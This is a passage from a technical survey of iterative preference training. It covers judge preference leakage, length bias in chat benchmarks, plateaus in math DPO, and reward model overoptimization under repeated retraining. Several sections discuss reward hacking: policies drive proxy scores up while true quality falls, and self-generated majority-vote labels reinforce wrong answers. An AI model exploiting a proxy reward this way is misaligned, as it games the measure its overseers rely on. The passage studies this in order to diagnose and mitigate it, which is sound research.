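A benchmark judge may also favor a model because of where that model's training data came from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the copies on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

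For two judges $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ii}$ be the win rate that judge $i$ gives to its own student, and $A_i$ the average of the win rates that both judges give to that student. The leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, every average is 50% and the score is 20%. The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which is a considerable bias, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect is common but not universal. The score fell to 8.9% when judges from the same series replaced the exact models that had written the data.

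The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the students had evidently learned recognizable styles. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

This may matter less for iterative DPO, because the 23.6% comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student copies the larger model's text. Li and colleagues also tested DPO. They fine-tuned the student on human-written data first, and used each large model only to choose between two sampled answers. The leakage score fell to 5.2% on average and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. At a win rate near 50%, a score of 2.7% corresponds to a gap of under three points between the judges, which is within sampling error.

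Leakage of that size can't explain a gain of 10 or 20 points. But the test covered only one round of DPO, and a policy trained on one judge's choices over several rounds may pick up more of that judge's preferences. The 7B length-penalty model was linked to GPT-4 indirectly, through a reward model fitted to GPT-4's rankings, and nobody has measured how much leakage this causes.

### Reasons to think the gains are real

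The few human checks on iterative and online training mostly agree with the automatic scores. In the 70B self-rewarding experiment, annotators preferred the final model to the baseline on 33 of 50 prompts and the baseline on 9. Guo and colleagues' human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO on summaries by 63.7% to 7.7%. The first check was small and used the paper's own authors as annotators, and raters in neither study compared every round with the one before. Still, these results make it unlikely that the improvement appears only in GPT-4's judgments.

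The gains also remain after correcting for length. The 7B model's length-controlled win rate rose by 21 points while its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, and Meta-Rewarding and DICE improved on the same measure. Changing the judge doesn't necessarily change the ranking of models. Dubois and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large repeat GPT-4 Turbo's evaluation of five models, and all three judges produced the same ranking, even though Mistral Large had to place two competitors above itself. Those five were general-purpose models with wide gaps between them, so the agreement is better evidence for the judges' reliability than for any one DPO result.

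Most likely, iterative training does produce chat answers that people prefer, but benchmark scores overstate the improvement by an unknown amount. The overstatement could be large, since Arena-Hard, which also had GPT-4 Turbo as its standard judge, showed no gain from the 7B model's last two rounds.

### Chat evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use several chat benchmarks with newer judges. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o as the judge for AlpacaEval 2, and uses GPT-4.1 to judge a second version of Arena-Hard with statistical controls for style and length. It also uses WildBench, which has 1,024 prompts, each with a human-reviewed grading checklist. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes such checklists as less open to reward hacking than AlpacaEval's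 general instruction to pick the better answer.

Some teams also use different judges for training and evaluation. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), a Qwen model selects the training data while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 evaluate the results, which removes the most direct form of leakage. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), however, still presents a new DPO variant mainly through length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

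Newer judges are less biased, but studies disagree about which biases remain. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in judges released up to April 2026, though two judges in commercial use still strongly favored answers based on their position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but almost no position bias. The tests differ in their prompts and in how they lengthen an answer, so a judge that passes one may fail the other.

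In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), harmless padding produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 in a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 in much stronger MiniMax models. A majority vote among several judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

Few researchers have rechecked the 2024 results with these tools. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* comes closest, and its self-rewarding baseline also improved with a newer Llama model and GPT-4o as the benchmark judge. However, that study still used AlpacaEval 2, the first Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. There appears to be no published test of the length-penalized 7B model on WildBench or the second Arena-Hard, although its developers have released the weights.

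## Repeated rounds on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers

A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code on test inputs. Neither check gives credit for length, confidence or tidy layout, so these checks mostly avoid the biases that make chat win rates hard to interpret.

All the studies in this section evaluate models against known answers, but only some also use them to build the training pairs. The others rely on the model's own majority vote or its own judgment. This difference helps show whether training stalled because the model ran out of problems it could still learn from or because it learned from wrong labels.

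Automatic checks can also accept bad solutions. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, whatever its reasoning, and a faulty program can pass a short list of tests. Most of these studies also train and test on problems from the same dataset, so their gains may be less general than they look.

### Pairs of right and wrong solutions

In the 70B self-rewarding experiment, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell slightly over two rounds. Several members of that team then replaced the self-judge with known answers, using a model of the same size. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that four rounds raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 81.6%.

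In each round, the model wrote 30 step-by-step solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. Solutions whose final answer matched the known one counted as winners and the rest as losers. The team added the human-written solution to the winners so that every problem had at least one. They then dropped problems with no wrong solutions and formed ten pairs for each of the others, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. All four iterations were preference rounds, since there was no supervised fine-tuning step. The reference in each round was the model from the start of that round.

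The team also changed the loss. With $y_w$ and $y_l$ as the winning and losing solutions, including their reasoning, and $|y_w|$ as the winner's length in tokens, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The second term is the ordinary loss for imitating a text, applied to the winner.

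The added term corrects a weakness of DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose the winner has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −60. Training could raise that by 10 and lower the loser's by 20, or lower the winner's by 40 and the loser's by 70. Both changes produce a gap of 30 and therefore the same DPO loss, about 0.05. The added term is 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the new loss is lower in the first case, where the correct solution becomes more likely.

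On the same first-round pairs, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1% with the added term and 61.8% without it (plain DPO). Plain DPO made the winning solutions less likely as training went on. Fine-tuning on the winners before plain DPO did not solve the problem, and accuracy was 60.3%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 17.7% with the added term and 12.4% with plain DPO, about the same as the seed model's 12.5%. The term made much less difference on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, where it raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.8%.

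Including the losing solutions in training also helped. Imitating only the winning solutions gave a lower score on GSM8K, 65.2%. Pang and colleagues found that this imitation raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones, which may explain the lower score.

### How the gains shrink

| Preference rounds | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
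| 1 | 73.1% (+17.5) | 84.8% (+7.0) | 17.7% (+5.2) |
| 2 | 78.0% (+4.9) | 86.2% (+1.4) | 19.9% (+2.2) |
| 3 | 81.1% (+3.1) | 86.7% (+0.5) | 20.8% (+0.9) |
| 4 | 81.6% (+0.5) | – | – |

On each test, the first round produced more than 60% of the total gain, and every later round added less than the one before. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The third round's gain was about twice that, and the score plateaued in the fourth round. On ARC-Challenge, the plateau may have begun in the second round.

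Pang and colleagues also ran a control that most of the chat studies lack. They doubled the number of pairs in a single round to match the total from two ordinary rounds. Accuracy rose only from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round reached 78.0%. The 3.2-point difference is about two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that sampling new solutions from the updated model helps more than taking extra solutions from the old one.

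Some of the improvement came from the model giving on its first try an answer it could already find by voting. Before training, the seed model scored 70.7% on GSM8K when the most common answer among 32 solutions to each problem was used, close to its single-answer score after one round of training. But the voting score also rose, to 88.7% after four rounds, so training also made the most common answer correct more often. On ARC-Challenge, the voting score rose by only five points.

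### Running out of useful problems

Pang and colleagues suspect that the gains shrank because every round used the same problems. A problem can produce a pair only if the model gets it right in some attempts and wrong in others. If the model solves it with probability $p$ and makes $N$ independent attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is

$$1-p^{N}-(1-p)^{N}$$

With ten attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always produces a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The chance falls to 40% when the model's success rate $p$ is 0.95 and to 10% when $p$ is 0.99. It is also 10% when $p$ is 0.01, so problems that are much too hard for the model rarely produce a pair either, unless someone supplies a correct solution. As the model improves, it solves more problems on every attempt but still fails the hardest ones.

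This happened in the ARC-Challenge run, which produced about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, even though the team made sampling more random in the third round to get more wrong answers. On GSM8K, the number of pairs hardly changed, but the gains still shrank. More random sampling kept up the supply of wrong solutions there, but many of them may have been slips that the model would not make in normal use. A steady number of pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that they remain useful for training.

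If a shortage of useful problems causes the plateau, new problems should delay it. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, where they trained two models on mathematics without human-checked answers. GPT-4o supplied the answers in the first preference round, and the policy's own most frequent answer served as the label in later rounds. From the second round on, they trained Mathstral-7B, Mistral's mathematics model, on the same 300,000 problems each time, and Llama-3.1-8B on about 160,000 new ones per round.

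| Preference rounds | Source of labels | Mathstral-7B on MATH, same problems | Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after fine-tuning) | – | 61.4% | 53.8% |
| 1 | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| 2 | Own majority vote | 67.8% | 55.9% |
| 3 | Own majority vote | 68.6% | 56.6% |
| 4 | Own majority vote | 68.2% | 57.0% |
| 5 | Own majority vote | – | 57.4% |
| 6 | Own majority vote | – | 57.8% |

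The run with reused problems stopped improving in its fourth round, while the run with new problems was still improving in its sixth and also finished with its highest GSM8K score, 89.6%.

This pattern is what the explanation predicts, but the support is weak. The runs differ in the model and the source of the problems, as well as in whether the problems were new. Over the three self-labelled rounds that both models completed, their gains were nearly the same, at 1.5 points for Mathstral and 2.0 for Llama. Llama's gain in each of those rounds was smaller than the standard error of about one point, and only its total gain of 2.8 points over five rounds is large enough to distinguish from noise. The team says it did not give Mathstral the new problems because Mathstral's developers had already trained it on that collection.

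Jiao and colleagues suggest that plateaus in iterative DPO occur because the supply of moderately difficult problems shrinks and because the quality of the automatically generated labels stops improving.

### When the labels are wrong

The second reason is easiest to examine in their coding experiments, where each label is a set of tests. A language model wrote inputs for each problem. The policy then wrote several programs and ran them on each input, and the most common output for that input became the "expected" output. A majority vote on a mathematics answer is the same procedure with one test and no input.

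Jiao and colleagues checked these tests against reference programs. In the first round, 62.7% of the expected outputs were correct. The share rose to 66.8% in the second round and stayed there in the third. Tests built from GPT-4o's programs were correct 82.4% of the time. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, still improved in all three rounds on the coding benchmark APPS, from 15.4% to 17.4%, 18.0% and 19.1%. Each round also introduced new problems, so it is unclear how much the plateau in test accuracy limited the model's improvement. A second run used GPT-4o's tests in the first round and the policy's own tests after that. It scored higher at first but also ended at 19.1%.

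The number of tests per problem made a large difference. One round of training raised the score from 15.4% to 17.4% with about ten generated tests per problem, but lowered it slightly, to 14.8%, when the team capped the generated tests at the number in the human-written set, about five on average. Training with the human-written tests gave 16.9%. At similar numbers, correct tests were clearly better than generated ones, but extra generated tests made up for their errors, probably because fewer faulty programs passed all of them. A round can therefore bring no gain because its tests are too weak, even when useful problems remain.

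Like the implicit reward, majority votes can reinforce early errors. If six of ten solutions share a wrong answer, the vote labels them as winners. After training on them, the model may give that answer in eight of ten solutions in the next round, so the label looks more reliable while the model is getting worse. A model could achieve perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every problem.

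*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested this reward in online reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model quickly became almost as accurate as one trained on the correct answers. The reward tracked correctness at first, but could later favor confidently wrong answers. Jiao and colleagues' runs were short and began with GPT-4o's labels, which may be why they plateaued rather than collapsed.

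When fewer problems produce informative pairs, accuracy levels off, and new problems of the right difficulty should help. When the reward is faulty, the training score can keep rising while true accuracy falls. New problems labeled by the same source can repeat the same errors, so the remedy is a better way to check answers. In all the runs covered here that trained on known answers, accuracy on the training task fell only slightly, if at all, in later rounds. The steep falls under self-rewarding, such as Llama-2's in the CREAM experiments, therefore look more like the result of bad labels than of repetition.

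An experiment with deliberately wrong labels supports this reading. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, reversed increasing shares of the preference labels before training Qwen2.5-7B for a single round. A small share of reversed labels did little harm, but accuracy dropped markedly as the share grew.

### Seven rounds on Qwen2.5

The same study contains one of the longest runs on problems with known answers. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Accuracy almost stopped rising after three rounds, and they suspected that the model's solutions had become too similar, so they compared a fixed sampling temperature of 0.7 with one that rose to 1.0 in rounds 4 and 5 and to 1.2 in rounds 6 and 7. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, on which the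 seed model scored 32.0%.

| Sampling temperature | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 44.5% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| Rising | 44.5% | 44.7% | 46.5% | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The first three rounds added 12.5 points. After that, the best result came in round 6 at both temperatures, and results were about two points higher at the higher temperature from round 5 on. More varied solutions might well have made training effective again, since they make it possible to learn from problems on which the model had stopped making mistakes.

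The averages are too noisy to settle the question. Two of the five equally weighted tests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, are very small, and solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.67 points. By a rough calculation, each average has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so both runs are compatible with a plateau from round 3 onward. The lead in three successive rounds also doesn't count as three separate confirmations, because each model was built on the one before.

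Tu and colleagues present the round-6 model as equal to models trained with reinforcement learning. Two such models, also trained on 8,000 MATH problems, averaged 46.9% and 47.7%, so the claim is reasonable, though choosing the best of seven rounds slightly favors the DPO model. The DPO run took about a day on four GPUs, while one of the other two models took a day and a half on 32 GPUs of a more powerful type.

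Having more problems did not clearly help here. A separate project applied iterative DPO to the same seed model with 200,000 problems and reached 47.0%. The recipes differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the number of problems may not fully explain plateaus. Gains also depend on the seed model. One round using known answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%.

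In another experiment, the team used a reward model that scores each reasoning step and retrained it every round on labels from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-7B's average on the same four tests rose from 56.7% to 62.7%, then 64.0%, then 65.8%. Three-quarters of the last gain came from one small test, Minerva-Math.

In the same run, single-answer accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 64.2% to 71.8%, 73.0% and 75.0% over three rounds. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 solutions rose from 78.4% to 81.4% in the first round and then stayed level, at 80.6% and 81.0%. After the first round, the model mostly became better at producing its own majority answer in one attempt.

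### Judging one step at a time

Not every problem has a known answer, and ordinary self-rewarding barely improved a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model. The process-based version by Zhang and colleagues narrows the judgment to one step at a time. The model proposes six possible next steps, compares them in pairs, and counts how many comparisons each step wins. The best and worst steps form a preference pair. The model then adds the best step to the solution and repeats the process for the next one.

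Comparing steps seems much easier than grading a whole solution. In a test, GPT-4o's comparisons of steps agreed with people 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time. The seed models had outside help in learning to judge, since their fine-tuning data included about 4,200 step comparisons with explanations by OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

| Preference rounds | 7B, six tests | 7B, four larger tests | 72B, six tests | 72B, four larger tests |
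|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3% | 64.0% | 55.9% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 54.2% | 66.3% | 59.3% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 66.5% | 60.6% | 70.6% |

Both models scored highest after the last round, so three rounds did not reach a clear limit. Much of the apparent gain again comes from AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. On the other four tests, the 7B model gained about 2.5 points and the 72B model 1.3, while self-rewarding on whole answers added 0.9 and 0.2 points over the same three rounds. Judging individual steps probably works better, but the advantage is smaller than it appears in the overall averages.

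The judge's accuracy did not improve. On 500 held-out comparisons, the 7B model scored 92.8% before the first round and 92.2% after the third, and the 72B model scored 95.6% both times. The policy therefore improved while the judge's quality stayed constant, as it can with a frozen reward model. Each round also used new questions, 400 in the first, 800 in the second and 1,200 in the third, so the models were less likely to run out of things to learn from them.

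### What rising accuracy can hide

Accuracy on a familiar test is weak evidence that a model can solve harder or different problems. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) checked whether models that gained accuracy got worse in other ways. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short Python programs). Each model started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the dataset's solutions. It then trained on its own solutions in one of three ways: imitating the correct ones (iterative SFT), DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or alternating between the two.

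Accuracy generally levelled off or declined slightly after four or five iterations. The first iteration was the supervised step, so in the DPO runs this means three or four preference rounds, much as in the other studies. The table gives each method's best accuracy across iterations. These figures are all a little optimistic because the peak was picked on the test set.

| Model and task | After first SFT | Iterative SFT | Iterative DPO | Alternating |
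|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, MATH | 5.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 15.3% | 18.7% | 15.7% | 17.7% |

Wu and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that DPO or the alternating method works best when more than half of a model's sampled answers to the test problems are correct, and that imitation works best otherwise. The rule fits 11 of their 12 combinations of model and task, all except Mistral-7B on MATH. But only four combinations fell below half, so the recommendation to use imitation is based on very few cases. Their DPO runs apparently lacked the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues found so important on MATH, which might explain DPO's poor results there.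 The alternating method, which brings imitation back in a separate step, beat plain DPO in all six rows.

The rest of their analysis used Mistral-7B. They first gave the fine-tuned model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed but a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them at least once. This suggests that training mainly taught the model to choose correct answers it could already produce. The evidence is weak for CommonsenseQA, where 64 guesses among five options will almost certainly include the right one, but more convincing for mathematics, where lucky guesses are rarer.

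They then measured how varied the solutions were. The model generated 50 solutions to each problem, and they counted distinct word sequences, used a separate language model to compare meanings, and counted distinct equations in the mathematics solutions. Variety fell on all these measures with all three training methods, among both correct and incorrect solutions. Iterative DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than iterative SFT. When solutions vary less, fewer problems get both correct and incorrect solutions, so useful pairs may run short sooner.

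For the last test, models trained on GSM8K tried the algebra problems in MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating method lowered accuracy on these unfamiliar problems. Iterative DPO raised it. The paper nevertheless counts DPO's result as a regression, because the gap between easy and hard problems widened. It measures that gap as

$$\text{disparity}=\frac{A_1-A_5}{A_1}$$

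where $A_1$ is accuracy at the easiest level and $A_5$ at the hardest. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but a higher disparity does not imply that. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the disparity would increase from 0.80 to 0.82 although the model had improved on both.

Other results on hard and unfamiliar problems are more encouraging. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,580 MATH problems that a fine-tuned Mathstral model got wrong even when its answer was chosen by a vote among 16 solutions. The model's single-answer accuracy on these problems rose from 19.6% to 26.7% over three preference rounds. Tu and colleagues' model, trained only on mathematics, improved its average score on five tests outside its training set from 46.0% to 51.4%. Most of that gain came from two coding tests,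 while its reading comprehension score hardly changed.

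## A simulation with a known true reward: retraining the reward model each round

Chat answers have no answer key, so a study of chat training can't measure the true reward directly. A simulation like the one by Gao and colleagues can measure it because a large reward model serves as the true reward. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy reward model frozen, as did most of the iterative DPO studies with a separate judge. The obvious remedy for overoptimization is to label the policy's latest answers and retrain the proxy before each round. In simulation, this removes much but not all of the overoptimization, and the result depends on what each round keeps from the earlier ones.

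### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they derived a prediction for it from their curve for reinforcement learning, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a retrained reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$ to the gold reward. The total is

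$$R_k(d)=d\,\big(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\big)$$

Splitting the distance into $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. The table uses made-up constants, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.3$ and $d=10$.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold reward | Gain from the extra round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 0.9 |

The gains shrink only because the total distance is fixed. If every round covered a distance of 10, each would add the same 3.1 points, and the formula would predict no plateau. In most experiments so far, rounds of similar length brought shrinking gains, so at least one of the assumptions probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to break down for very short rounds. Taken literally, it implies that splitting the distance finely enough yields unlimited reward.

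Under these assumptions, retraining helps only with the errors behind the $\beta$ term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The $\alpha$ term reflects random noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, and both follow a normal distribution, a rise of 1 in the proxy score brings an expected rise of only 0.8 in the gold score. More rounds don't fix this, because choosing answers by a noisy score always means choosing partly for noise.

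More rounds don't help with bad labels either. For example, annotators may prefer answers that only appear to do what they asked, and a reward model retrained on their new labels will learn the same mistake. The simulation can't show this kind of error because its labels are correct by definition.

### Four rounds with a 7B model as the truth

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues had left for later work. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences.

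A round in their setup runs like this:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model marks the better one.
2. A new proxy reward model trains on the labels, always starting from the same checkpoint.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples answers, scores them, and shifts the policy toward the better ones in small, limited steps.

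They ran four rounds of each configuration, nearly always with eight random seeds, and scored the policy on 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps. The KL penalty was very weak. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) lowers the reward by only 0.02 points. Some policies did diverge that far, which left ample room for overoptimization.

Overoptimization was severe in the first round. Beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats, the gold reward dropped below zero while the proxy reward stayed high. The best configuration trained each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the SFT model. With this configuration, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed in every round, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at a given KL distance. The improvements were small after about three rounds, and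 some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the proxy and gold rewards, because a policy trains toward the highest-scoring answers and average scores can hide errors there. They rescaled both rewards to have the same mean and variance, then measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy first fell during training and then rose again at high KL, most steeply in the first round.

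This statistic compares the overall spread of the two sets of rewards, not the rewards for each answer, so two reward models could have a discrepancy of zero and still rank the answers in opposite orders. In the fourth round, reward models trained on only the newest labels had a consistently low discrepancy but led to lower gold rewards than models trained on all the labels. The gold reward is therefore a better measure than the discrepancy.

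### Pooling labels from all rounds

The reward model's training data made a large difference. Wolf and colleagues compared training it on all labels so far, only the latest 1,000, or a mixed sample of 1,000 from all rounds. In these runs, the policy restarted from the SFT model each round and trained against the newest reward model. All three options prevented the collapse at high KL, but using all labels gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This option was already ahead in the second round. Limiting each prompt to one appearance in the mixed sample helped very little.

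By the fourth round, pooling also gave the reward model 4,000 labels, compared with 1,000 for the alternatives. This difference could matter a lot at such small numbers. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Their models and data were different, so the threshold may not be the same here, but the first reward model in each of Wolf and colleagues' runs was probably weak because it had so few labels.

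The runs that used only the latest labels had no more labels than the first round but did much better, so labels on newer answers do help. Pooling labels across rounds did better still, but this could be due to the larger number of labels alone. Wolf and colleagues do not report a run with one round of 4,000 labels on the SFT model's answers, which would have been equivalent to Pang and colleagues' control with twice as many pairs in mathematics.

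*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in stages without new labels. It reweights the original comparisons to account for how the policy has changed since they were collected. The paper reports a higher final reward than with standard PPO, which stagnates early. Some of the benefit of retraining may therefore come from making the reward model accurate on the policy's current answers, even without new information. Unlike new labels, though, reweighting can't supply judgments on kinds of answers that are missing from the original data.

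### Keeping the old reward models

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the reward models from earlier rounds. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights into a single model, or used the lowest score any of them gave (worst-case optimization). With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both worked considerably better, and by the fourth round their results came close to those from pooling the labels.

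Ensembles had looked more promising within a single round. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They also tested a score that subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y)=\bar R(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(x,y)\big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the score from model $i$, $\bar R$ is the average score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three models score an answer 4.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and the first is wrong. The average is 2.1, so the first model's error raises the score a good deal. The worst-case score is 1.0, and the penalized score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 1.1.

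Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to mimic disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model, and there was no overoptimization with the two cautious scores. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

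Disagreement means different things in the two kinds of ensemble. Models trained on the same data disagree mostly by chance, so a large disagreement suggests that the data doesn't determine the right score. The models in Wolf and colleagues' ensembles had trained on answers from different policies, so a disagreement may only mean that the older models had never seen such an answer. All the models may also overrate an answer, in which case even the worst-case score is too high. Coste and colleagues also had far more data, with labels for up to 46,000 prompts.

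### Restarting the policy or carrying it forward

The third choice was where the policy should start each round. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the SFT model, continuing from the last policy, and starting from a point in between. For the last option, they interpolated between the weights at the start and end of the previous round:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

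With $\eta=1$, the policy simply continues from where it stopped. Smaller values undo part of the last round's training.

Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. These policies used the mixed sample of labels rather than the pooled set, so their results are not directly comparable with the best configuration. But policies that restarted and used the same kind of mixed sample improved in every round, so the starting point made the difference.

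Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which means the policy's answers become less varied with prolonged training. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes gives, so once the policy nearly always gives the same kind of bad answer, a better reward model has few good answers to reward.

Interpolated policies improved steadily on average and did better with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. Wolf and colleagues suspect that interpolation might catch up with restarting after more rounds. Restarting also has a drawback, because each round discards the policy's progress and trains it again from the SFT model. The reward model improves from round to round but the policy's starting point does not, which may be one reason for the plateau. Gao and colleagues' formula does not describe restarting, since it assumes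 that each round continues from where the last one stopped.

### When retraining reinforces an error

Ideally, the loop would settle on a reward model that doesn't change when it is retrained on the answers of a policy optimized against it. There is a general proof that repeated retraining converges to such a point, but Wolf and colleagues explain that it doesn't cover their setup, because it requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's answers, and PPO doesn't guarantee that. Even if the loop did converge, the resulting reward model could still be inaccurate.

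*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can even make the errors worse. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so the policy influences the reward model that will later score it. Ordinary training ignores this influence by treating the reward model as fixed. The policy can then settle on answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers come to dominate the data for the next reward model. A reward model too simple to represent what people want may keep making the same error.

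To include the policy's influence, Gauthier and colleagues derive an effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle\,\bar g,\;I(x,y)\,\big\rangle$$

The vector $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if the answer $y$ gets slightly more weight in its training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the average score of the policy's answers. Their inner product is the effect of the answer on the policy's future scores. It is usually negative for an overrated answer, because training on accurate labels would lower that answer's score. The method depends on accurate labels, because the same term could otherwise reward the policy for pushing the reward model toward higher scores.

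Calculating this term exactly would take too much compute for a language model, so in the simplest case the method instead uses the change in an answer's score between two successive reward models. If retraining lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.2, the method subtracts a multiple of 0.8, on the assumption that the reward model still overrates the answer. CREAM also compared successive judges, but only to decide how much to trust their rankings.

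Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea with a small neural network as the reward model and a known true reward. Ordinary training approached the best solution and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The correction in this test used the true reward, which nobody has in practice. Ordinary training did substantially better with a larger reward model. The reward model learned from only the 50 most recent samples. Each of the 4,000 iterations added five new samples, so each sample dropped out after about ten iterations, whereas pooling would have kept the older ones.

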